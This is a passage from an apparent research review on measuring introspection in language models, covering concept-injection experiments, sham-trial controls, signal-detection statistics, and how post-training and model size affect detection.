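A graded score needs sham trials as much as a yes-or-no score does, and they have to vary. Suppose an injection adds 0.1 to the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" on every trial. If all the sham trials use one fixed prompt, they all have the same gap, and every injection trial scores higher than every sham trial. The AUROC is then 1 for an effect too small to matter. Varying the wording and the preceding conversation would make the gap differ across sham trials, so a shift of 0.1 would barely raise the AUROC above chance.

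Effects on control questions have to be measured on the same scale as the main result. If the main result is a shift in logits, the control results should be too, and the control questions should have starting probabilities close to that of the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald's question about another model is a better control in this respect than a question about penguins, because it has the same subject and much of the same wording.

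The score also needs a known chance level. Accuracy has one but depends on the criterion. The Qwen coding model scored 69.6%, but with its d′ of 2.15 and the best possible criterion, it would reach about 86% under the usual bell-curve assumption. The AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 and doesn't depend on the criterion.

Making readings comparable across models is the hardest requirement to meet. Kulveit and colleagues used injection strengths of 20 for Qwen 32B, 10 for Qwen 72B and 2.5 for Llama 70B, but these numbers are not on a common scale. One solution would be to match injections by their effect on something other than the detection question, such as the model's predictions on ordinary text. The choice of concepts also matters. vgel and colleagues say they picked their nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so their results may overstate how well it detects concepts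 in general.

| Measure | Sham trials and controls | Chance level | Comparable across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | Has both, but probabilities can hide a bias on control questions | No difference from sham trials | No, it depends on the starting probability |
| Odds of "yes" in middle layers | Has both, but factual questions miss narrower biases | Same odds as on sham trials | No, the best layer and the scale differ |
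| AUROC from the logit gap | Needs varied sham trials and matched control questions | 0.5 | Yes, with matched injections |
| Mutual information | Shuffled lists remove position bias; does not test detection | 0 bits | Only with the same list and equally good vectors |
| Sentence localization | The other sentences serve as sham trials | 1/N | Yes, with matched injections |
| Expected rating from 0 to 9 | Other probes serve as controls, and most ratings fail the test | No association | No, the question disturbs each model differently |

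Sentence localization, which Hahami and colleagues used on three sizes of Llama, comes closest to meeting all the requirements. It becomes a graded measure if experimenters record how far the logit of the correct sentence number exceeds those of the other numbers. But it can't measure whether a model would notice an injection unprompted. The AUROC from the logit gap is the best candidate for that, and Kulveit and colleagues already record the logits it requires. Their experiment would also need varied sham trials, matched injections and several sizes of one model family before the resulting curve could show whether the rise is steep or gradual.

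## Changes in self-monitoring without a change in size

Training can change how well a model detects injections without changing its number of parameters, so a curve of self-monitoring against size means little unless the models on it had similar training. Some of the clearest evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage of training, which lets researchers test the same network before and after each stage.

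### From supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization

After pretraining, OLMo-3.1-32B went through three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples of good responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage, reinforcement learning, strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

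The OLMo developers used a method called direct preference optimization, which minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[(log π(w) − log π₀(w)) − (log π(l) − log π₀(l))]).

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, and π₀ is the same probabilities in a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and larger values of β keep the model closer to the copy. The loss falls when the ratio of π(w) to π(l) is higher than the same ratio in the copy.

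Macar and colleagues asked each checkpoint Lindsey's question, using his 50 concepts. The base and supervised checkpoints often reported noticing a thought on sham trials and did not distinguish injection trials from sham trials. The preference-trained checkpoint was the first to distinguish them, detecting some injections with a false-alarm rate close to zero. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from −11.5 points in the supervised checkpoint to +9.8 points in the preference-trained one. The share of injection trials on which the model detected and correctly named the concept rose only from 1.7% to 3.5%.

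Only the first measure appears to change abruptly. The change of sign in the difference between hit and false-alarm rates is important because it implies that preference optimization improved discrimination between the two kinds of trial, as well as making the model less ready to say "yes". A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has equal hit and false-alarm rates whatever its criterion, so a stricter criterion alone would have moved the difference towards zero but not past it. If the preference-trained checkpoint's true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, its d′ was about 1.8.

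The −11.5 is harder to interpret because the grader counted only coherent replies, and strong injections garble some replies. The score could mean that injections made the supervised checkpoint less likely to claim that it noticed something. But a model that said "yes" equally often with and without injections could also get a negative score, because its garbled replies would not count. This could hide a weak ability. An AUROC for each checkpoint would show whether the supervised one already had some graded signal.

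### Which part of the training matters

To find which part of the method caused the change in self-monitoring, Macar and colleagues trained the supervised checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one part at a time.

| Further training of the supervised checkpoint | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Detection with correct naming |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Preference optimization | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
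| Preference optimization without the frozen copy | +12.8 points | 5.8% |
| A different loss that contrasts the two responses | +14.3 points | 6.8% |
| Preference optimization with shuffled labels | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| Preference optimization with reversed labels | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy | −15.6 points | 4.8% |

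All three methods that contrast a preferred response with a rejected one produced discrimination. Training on the preferred responses alone did not, even with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. The labels also had to be correct. Preference optimization also worked when applied directly to the base model (+8.4 points), so the supervised stage isn't necessary.

The subject of the preference pairs mattered much less. Macar and colleagues sorted the pairs into eight domains, such as code, science and safety. The model could still discriminate when any one domain was removed, with scores between +8.3 and +14.2 points. Training on a single domain produced scores from +3.8 points (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual text). The model evidently didn't need specific training in how to talk about itself.

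Ranking these models by correct naming alone would be misleading. The two models trained only on preferred responses correctly named the concept on 4.6% and 4.8% of injection trials, compared with 3.5% for the released preference-trained checkpoint. Of the three, only the released checkpoint separated injection trials from sham trials.

Preference optimization doesn't always work. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the OLMo score was −0.3 points. When Macar and colleagues applied the method to the base version of Google's Gemma3-27B, the best result was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the assistant that Google released. Most of the Gemma assistant's ability must come from other data or stages in Google's post-training. Macar and colleagues did not establish why contrasting two responses has this effect.

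The results also don't show how abruptly the ability appears. Training on the 5,000 pairs took 625 updates, and the scores come only from before the first update and after the last. Discrimination could have grown steadily over those updates or appeared within a few dozen.

### What the base model can already do

A base model that fails Lindsey's question can pass a different test. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has had no post-training, on sentence localization. The model picked the right sentence out of nine 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. OLMo-3.1-32B starts from this same base, according to the model list in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026).

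They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations, and ran both tests on checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even on the untrained network, the classifier reached 37.2%. So the activations contained the location almost from the start, but the model learned to report it only later in pretraining.

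These figures come from a favourable setting. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and Rubin and colleagues chose to inject it at the first layer after seeing the results of a wider search. With the injection at layer 6, the base model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time. Sentence localization also doesn't test whether a model would notice an injection unprompted.

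Even so, preference optimization probably didn't create the underlying information. A commenter on the forum post by Macar and colleagues similarly suggested that this kind of training may connect representations the model already has to its reports. The order of development in OLMo fits that suggestion. Information about an injection was present first, answers about its location became reliable during pretraining, and yes-or-no detection followed in post-training, all without a change in the network's size.

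### A graded signal behind a default "no"

Macar and colleagues traced such a route in Gemma3-27B. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used a tool that breaks the later layers' computation into features, which are patterns that each respond to a particular kind of text or content.

Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features respond to the disturbance, though each contributes little. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. Each becomes steadily more active as the injection gets stronger, but only for some directions of the injected vector. When the concept is "granite", for example, they include features for geological terms.

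The evidence carriers suppress a second group of features in layers 45 to 61, called gates, which push the answer towards "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection, which is why the model normally answers "no". As the injection gets stronger, the gates become less active, and if they weaken enough, the model can answer "yes".

Several interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the 200 top-ranked gates to their sham-trial values during injection trials, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injection-trial values into sham trials, the model claimed to notice a thought on up to 25.1% of them. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but resetting the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" made no measurable difference. The model therefore seems to answer "yes" mainly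 because a push towards "no" has been removed.

In terms of signal detection theory, the evidence carriers supply the internal evidence and the gates do much to set the criterion. The evidence can grow smoothly while the answer changes abruptly. Macar and colleagues showed this by blending the average vector for concepts the model rarely detected with the average vector for concepts it often detected. As they moved the blend steadily from the first vector to slightly past the second, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that "yes" answers from five models also rose along S-shaped curves as random disturbances got stronger.

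The results for single concepts also suggest a threshold. Gemma3-27B detected injections on 38% of trials on average, but few concepts had rates close to that average. Of 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and failed to detect another 63 in any of 100 trials. If larger models had slightly stronger evidence and the same gates, many concepts could cross the threshold within a narrow range of sizes, and the hit rate would rise steeply without any new mechanism. This is a conjecture, because the circuit was found in a model of only one size.

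There is evidence that a new mechanism emerges between training stages. The gates responded much more weakly to injections in Gemma's base model, and disabling any single component in that model had no meaningful effect on detection. However, Macar and colleagues analysed the base model with the tool built for the assistant, which could miss features that only the base model has.

The shrinking gap between the "yes" and "no" logits in *Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation for the difference between the stages. Gemma's base model said "yes" on 42.3% of sham trials, so its gap was probably small and had little room to shrink. After post-training, the model confidently answered "no" by default, so the same shrinkage could produce hits without self-monitoring.

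A control with random vectors counts against this explanation, at least for Gemma. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemma-3-27B about injected thoughts while the model was shown a plain grey image. The model reported a thought on 44.7% of trials with a concept vector and on none of 150 trials with random vectors of the same relative size. A general shrinkage should have affected both kinds of trial, unless random vectors disturb the later layers much less than concept vectors do.

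### A higher hit rate with the same sensitivity

Macar and colleagues tested how far post-training hides the ability by reducing Gemma3-27B's trained tendency to refuse and repeating the test at half the usual injection strength. The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

A reader who saw only the hit rates would conclude that the model had become about six times better at noticing injections. The false alarms suggest that it had also become readier to say "yes". With the reduced refusal tendency,

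d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81.

The d′ before the change depends on the true false-alarm rate, which may have been slightly above the observed 0%:

| True false-alarm rate before the change | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| 0.3% | 1.51 | 1.81 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.81 |

If the true rate was 0.1%, sensitivity was about 1.8 in both cases, and the whole increase in hits came from a looser criterion. If the rate was 1%, sensitivity rose by about two thirds.

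Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues separately estimated this rate for the same model. Without any injection, the model reported a thought on three of 972 trials, or 0.3%. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.1% to 0.9%, covers nearly the whole range in the table. The rate also may not carry over, because their prompts included images. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sham trials without a false alarm.

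Small details of the prompt can also change the rate. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt. They found that some higher numbers caused false alarms, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

The example also shows a weakness of subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The difference rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points, although sensitivity may not have changed. Its sign is informative, as it was for OLMo, but its size depends on the criterion.

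Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and estimated detection from the logits. The peak gain in hit rate minus false-alarm rate ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest of the five models, to 58.2 in Gemma3-27B. Correcting for refusals would therefore raise the points on a plot of detection against size by different amounts.

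### Training a model to report injections

The next intervention on Gemma3-27B changed far less of the network. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers, which they added to the output of one layer on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report injections correctly and deny them on sham trials. On 100 new concepts, the hit rate rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, and the model gave no false alarms.

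A looser criterion would normally have raised false alarms too, so the vector probably improved sensitivity. The vector was the same on every trial, so it carried no information about whether a concept had been injected or which one. That information had to come from computation the network already did. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model had a latent ability that ordinary prompting fails to bring out.

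Training can go further if it changes more of the network. In November 2025, *Training Introspective Behavior* described a 7B model that succeeded on 0.4% of trials before training, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. After training, it succeeded on 85% of trials at the best injection strength and 70% over all strengths, with no false alarms. The expanded version, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), covers seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others.

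| Model | Hit rate before training | Hit rate after training | Correct naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in sham trials. With 125 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, but even then the trained Qwen 7B model would have a d′ of about 3.

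It is less clear that this training revealed an existing ability. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may solve the task by creating a mechanism specific to it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model had a d′ of only 0.017 for distinguishing a targeted change in its activations from a random one of equal impact, which is little sign of a hidden ability to do so.

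The trained detectors were also narrow. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected those that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors and almost none of the rest. It had learned to recognise a family of vectors, a more limited skill than noticing that something is wrong. However, the network already carried injected vectors to its last layer in a similarly regular way before this training, so the training may have redirected an existing computation.

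The same model shows that self-monitoring can improve sharply while general ability falls. After training, Gemma 2 9B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on maths word problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. This loss isn't inevitable, since the 1B model that Hahami and colleagues trained to localize injections kept nearly all of its general ability.

Rivera and Africa's results also suggest a sharp threshold in the model's answers. Their trained Gemma model detected 0% of injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. They explain this with a signal that grows in proportion to injection strength and is compared with a fixed criterion. But under the usual bell-curve assumption, the detection rates at strengths 1 and 2 imply a hit rate of about 29% at 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The model had no hits at 0.5 and no false alarms, so its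 change from "no" to "yes" was more abrupt than their explanation predicts.

### Plots against size

Post-training changed hit rate minus false-alarm rate by 21 points in one OLMo network and by 41 in Gemma, where the base model scored −2.7. Those changes are at least as large as the gap between Opus 4.1 and a Claude model that never succeeded. A plot with one released model at each size therefore can't separate the effects of size and post-training. If a developer changed its preference data between a medium and a large model, the result could look like a size threshold.

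Training reversed the trend with size in the two Llama models that Rivera and Africa tested, although neither model changed size. Before this training, the hit rate was 8.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model. After both received the same training, the rates were 43.3% and 86.9%, respectively. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since the trained Qwen 7B model did about as well as the trained Llama 70B model.

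Researchers could separate the effects of size and post-training using existing models. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and each has base, supervised, preference-trained and final checkpoints. Running the same test on all sixteen checkpoints would show how scores change with size at each stage. If scores rose with size only at the preference-trained and final stages, larger models would be gaining more from the same kind of training. If scores at those two stages were well above the others but did not change with size, post-training would account for the ability and size would add little.

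## Whether the tests measure self-monitoring

The trend in one test's scores across all sixteen OLMo 2 checkpoints would describe self-monitoring only if a model needs self-monitoring to score well, and several researchers doubt that it does. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection. *Privileged access* means the right answer depends on something in the model's activations that nobody could work out from the prompt alone. *Second-order computation* means the model represents a fact about its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and bases its report on that representation.

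The second condition is hard to meet because a language model uses its activations for everything it does. A model has to draw on its own activations to judge whether a review is favourable, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using activations and introspecting on them to the difference between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

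This is a strong definition, close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, starts from an even stronger one, in which the standard cases are conscious episodes that a person chooses to attend to. A developer who only wants reliable warnings from a model wouldn't need it to be conscious, and perhaps wouldn't need second-order computation either. But the model would still need privileged access, because without it the model's report adds nothing to what a careful reader of the prompt already knows.

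### Labels that the text gives away

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which a model predicts measurements of its own activations. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the model first reads short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Some statements describe something unethical, as this one would if "loved" were changed to "hated". The researchers train a simple classifier to identify the unethical statements from the model's activations at one layer. The classifier defines a direction in activation space, and they sort the statements into two groups by their position along it. In a fresh run, they show the model some statements labelled by group and ask it to label a new one.

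The models did this well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection. But the two groups largely correspond to ethical and unethical statements, which a model can tell apart from the text alone. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The model's activations along the classifier's direction still determined each statement's group, but the groups no longer had an obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always guessing the more common group.

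That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions may be hard to infer from labelled examples, even for a model with full access to its activations. A second, more convincing control uses another version of the task, in which the direction is the one along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the averaged input word vectors, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B at predicting the groups, and results for the 70B model were similar.

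They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the model reads a false statement that contradicts a fact it has learned. It then has to predict which of three groups its activations fall into, based on how strongly they favour each answer. When predicting how strongly they favoured the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", and not the false statement, was right 50% of the time. This shows that a system can pass the test without privileged access, though the classifier wasn't necessarily the better learner, because it learned from many more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt.

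If larger models scored higher on either test, the result would therefore be hard to interpret. They tend to be better at picking up a pattern from examples, so their scores could improve without any self-monitoring.

One solution is to compare the model with an outsider. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

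The right quantity to plot against size would then be the model's lead over the outsider. Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time and an outsider with equal resources is right 55% of the time, while a large model is right 80% of the time and its outsider 79%. The raw score rises by 20 points, but the lead shrinks from five points to one.

Other tests do seem to require privileged access. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen preferences about things like apartments and holidays. The training examples showed the choices but not the preferences. When later asked how much weight they had given each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and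 0.50 with the weights their choices implied. For models without this training, the correlations were about zero, so the answers could not be guessed from the prompt.

Even this result does not establish whether the model performs second-order computation, because training might have stored a fact such as "this person cares about price", which the model could recall without monitoring any decision. The scores also do not suggest a threshold between the two models, since the smaller one did almost as well.

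### Altered prompts and altered activations

Concept injection meets the first condition because the injected vector is not in the prompt. The dispute is over what a model detects when it answers "yes." In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so his scores can't distinguish between the two.

Singh and colleagues separated them with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. At first, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported a thought on ordinary sham trials and detected a fair share of injections, much as the Claude models had. But they also often reported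 an injected thought on gaslight trials.

With only two options, that answer is not clearly wrong, because neither option describes a prompt that tells a model what to think about, and "injected thought" is arguably closer. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, "the text was manipulated". Llama then scored close to chance and chose "activations" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the two-way test but failed the three-way one. For every wording they tried, no model that passed the two-way test passed the three-way version.

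These failures partly reflect trouble with the answer options. A model could identify the manipulation on a gaslight trial just by reading. A model that misses it has failed a task that needs no self-monitoring, which makes its errors on injection trials harder to interpret. There would be clearer evidence of a self-monitoring failure if a model answered the gaslight trials correctly but still mistook injections for text or for no manipulation.

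Singh and colleagues also accept that the three-way test doesn't settle whether a model has second-order representations. A model could register a thought about the sea but not its source, and so fail the test. It could also pass by learning the typical signature of an injection, without monitoring anything. They conclude only that two-way success gives no evidence that reports track changes to activations in particular.

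The main reply is that "anything unusual" is too broad a description of what the models detect. Gemma 3 27B reported thoughts for many concept vectors but for no random vectors, and Macar and colleagues traced its answers to a specific circuit. Kulveit also argues that generic noise can't explain the results for Qwen 32B, because the model could partly identify which of nine concepts the experimenter had added, although two concepts accounted for most of that success. These findings show that detection depends on what the experimenter adds as well as how much, but not that the model represents the change as a change to itself.

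### Shrinking confidence and leaking concepts

*Introspection or entropy?* proposes a two-step explanation of the model's whole report that doesn't involve self-monitoring. First, an injection weakens the model's preference for "no", just as it weakens confident answers to factual questions. Second, once the model has said "yes", the still-active injection makes the word for the concept likely to come next. The author calls this concept leakage.

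To test it, the author asked whether the model had detected a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans". The injected concept matched that word on some trials and was very different, such as "masquerades", on others. A model that can tell what is in its activations should lean more towards "yes" when the two match. None of 14 open models, ranging from a Gemma with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen with 235 billion, did so to a statistically significant degree. However, the comparison pools seven layers and five injection strengths, so it could miss an ability that works at only a few of those 35 settings, as sentence localization seems to in the 3B Llama.

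The author then reversed the question and asked, "Was this a control trial?" After an injection, the correct answer is "no". A general bias towards "yes" would push the model the wrong way, while self-monitoring would push it towards "no" without a similar push on factual questions. The results followed neither pattern consistently:

| Model | Question about a control trial | Factual questions whose answer is yes |
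|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Qwen 14B | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" |
| Mistral 123B | Towards "no" | Towards "yes" |
| Qwen 235B | Towards "no" | Towards "no" |

Only the Mistral model moved as expected if it were monitoring itself. The two largest models moved in the right direction on the question about injections and the two smaller ones did not, but the author singles out these cases for discussion, so they can't establish a trend. When the author plotted individual questions instead of averages for each model, most of the irregularities disappeared, leaving the same shrinkage towards zero.

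Shrinkage alone cannot explain why some models have detection rates above 50%. Even if the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" shrank to zero, the two answers would only become equally likely, so a model that had to choose between them would say "yes" at most half the time. Macar and colleagues found 55 concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected on at least 90% of trials. Something else must make "yes" more likely than "no" for these concepts, which could be self-monitoring, a more specific kind of anomaly detection, or an effect of those particular vectors. Shrinkage remains a plausible explanation for low detection rates, including those of around 20%.

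In December 2026, Shiller, who works at the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, tested how much several such rival explanations could account for. He also examined how accurate answers relate to denials of mental states, which models may produce because they represent themselves as AIs. He concluded that complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection", though definitive conclusions are not yet possible. His argument partly rests on the assumption that introspection shouldn't be presumed a likely result of current training. Someone who thought it likely from the outset could attribute the same messy results to flaws in the tests.

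Denials can also distort trends with model size, as they did for Qwen2.5 32B in *Introspection at Scale*. If developers train their larger assistants more heavily to deny having thoughts, a real improvement could look like a decline.

### A null result in eight open models

Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California looked for self-monitoring in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found none. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), he altered a model's activations while it worked on a question from a standard benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The controls were sham trials, random perturbations, and an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

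The study includes over 78,000 measurements. In its largest set of trials, the pooled AUROC was 0.5007, and Ferrara calculated that the true advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points. Those results come from 11,216 pairs of trials, all from two models of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison across all eight models has only 508 pairs and also shows no discrimination overall (d′ = 0). It provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the smallest model contributed ten pairs and one of the two largest contributed twelve.

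The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered in the required format on only about one trial in seven, so most of its replies were unusable. When Ferrara counted unusable replies as "no change" instead of dropping them, the model's d′ rose from 0 to 0.83, because more replies were unusable on sham trials. The same choice moved the pooled d′ for the two 7B models from slightly above zero to −0.12. A plot of d′ against model size could therefore show a threshold or a decline only because of how the experimenter scored badly formatted answers.

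The AUROC in this study also comes from the models' written answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, whatever its logits are. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5 7B answered "no change" on every usable trial, and Mistral 7B nearly always reported a change. The null result shows that the written answers carry no information, but it doesn't rule out a graded signal in the logits when the answer stays the same.

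#### What the activations and confidence ratings contain

Ferrara checked for such a signal with probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations. At the altered layer, the probes separated intervention from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At the deeper layers he tested, they made no errors on the 48 examples held back from training, so the information was available close to the output. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. Rubin and colleagues' classifier could sometimes locate an injection even in an untrained network.

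To check that his procedure could detect a success, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report one kind of alteration. The model was right on all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials, with directions it had not seen in training. Its d′ of 5.15 comes from a standard correction for perfect scores. With 100 trials of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as about 3%, which would make the true d′ about 3.8, still far above what any ordinary model achieved.

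Qwen's confidence was more informative than its answers. Its average confidence in "no change" was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on intervention trials, and this confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara chose this result as the largest of eight, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.572 to 0.723, is entirely above 0.5. The difference in confidence could reflect a weak form of self-monitoring that doesn't affect the answer, or the shrinkage that *Introspection or entropy?* describes, if the intervention made the model less sure of everything. Asking for confidence in an unrelated answer on the same trials would help to distinguish these explanations.

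The random perturbations complicate the null result further. GLM-4 9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reported a change on 4 of 88 sham trials and 6 of 90 trials with the intended intervention, but on 38% of trials with a random perturbation. If we treat the random perturbations as the ones to be detected,

d′ = z(0.38) − z(0.045) = −0.31 + 1.69 = 1.4.

So the model's answers changed in response to some alterations of its activations. Ferrara matched the size of GLM's random perturbations but not their effect on its output, and he interprets such responses as reactions to disturbance in general. A bias toward answering yes is also possible, since there were no factual questions to test for it. Either way, the finding that no model detected the intervention does not mean that no model reacted to any intervention.

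### Why models of similar size pass and fail

Ferrara's models are about the same size as several that did well on other tests. The studies that used those tests differ from his in many ways, but some comparisons keep the model the same and change mainly one thing.

| What changes | Model | Less favourable condition | More favourable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Llama 8B | Yes or no: injection shifts factual answers just as much | Choice of five sentences: about 88% right, against 20% for guessing |
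| Layer and strength | Llama 3B | Average over all settings: 14.4%, against 10% for guessing | Best setting: 100% |
| What the experimenter adds | Gemma 3 27B | Random vectors: reports a thought on 0% of trials | Concept vectors: 44.7% |
| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | No training on the task: AUROC 0.5 | Training on the task: AUROC about 1 |

In the first comparison, a model can answer an open question with a habitual "yes" or "no", while a choice between sentences cancels such habits. Ferrara's localization question, about which layer had changed, was also open, and in 967 of 1,184 intervention trials the model answered that it couldn't name one. Hahami and colleagues had the model choose between sentences, with no option to decline. A model could therefore do well on their question and badly on Ferrara's without contradiction, particularly since training text gives it much more practice at referring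 to sentences than to layers.

The second comparison concerns the strength and location of the intervention. Ferrara altered layer 16 in all eight models and used one strength for most of them. For Qwen 7B, he also adjusted the random control until its effect on the output was within about 1% of the intervention's. Testing one layer at mostly one strength avoids the luck involved in picking the best score from many settings, but it would miss an ability that appears only at certain other layers and strengths. Later trials on three of the models covered six depths, along with attention heads and individual features, and also found no sign of the ability, so an unlucky choice of layer is less likely to fully explain the negative results.

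His interventions also contained no concept for the model to name. Some set activations to zero or scaled them, and a missing pattern may be harder to notice than an added one. Lindsey's experiments are consistent with this, since Opus 4.1 detected only nine of 100 random vectors. The null and positive results are therefore compatible. Small models carry information about many disturbances, and they can use it when they are given a short list of answers and the disturbance is a strong concept vector at a suitable layer. They don't reliably report it when asked whether anything has changed.

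We can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed to Ferrara's null result. To find out, researchers could inject concept vectors at several strengths into his eight models and ask both kinds of question, with the same sham trials throughout. They would also need to record the logits, which could show a graded signal even if a model always gives the same answer.

### If the tests capture only anomaly detection

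If concept injection measures only how well a model detects that something is unusual, detection could still improve with size. A model that predicts text better may have a more precise estimate of what its activations should look like in a given context, so the same injected vector would stand out more. This is a conjecture, but it would make the trend a by-product of general ability, and the underlying sensitivity could grow smoothly even if the model's answers changed abruptly.

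Gaslight trials can test this. Suppose a small model reports an injected thought on 10% of injection trials and 10% of gaslight trials, and a larger model does so on 60% of both. The larger model's hit rate is 50 points higher, but neither model distinguishes altered activations from altered prompts. If the larger model instead reported an injected thought on 60% of injection trials and 20% of gaslight trials, its d′ for distinguishing the two would be about 1.1. Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of trial on only a few models from different families, so nobody yet knows which pattern holds as size increases.

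Anomaly detection and self-monitoring may also overlap more than this contrast implies. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also report signals that arise within the model's own computation. If that holds more widely, models that get better at detecting anomalies could also get better at reporting ordinary states. The evidence comes from models trained for the task, and the paper takes no position on whether models without such training have privileged access.

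Another training study found less overlap. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect concept vectors with 100% accuracy and name them with 84%. Training on detection alone did little for identification, and neither kind of training helped much with controlling concepts. This matters because, as better evidence of second-order computation, Singh and colleagues would want a supposed monitor to work across different kinds of abnormality. They would also want the rest of the network to use its output, for example to express more caution, and they would want experiments to separate the monitor from its likely cue. If a model seems to detect injections by the overall size of its activations, experimenters should try injections that leave that size unchanged, and large activations with no injection.

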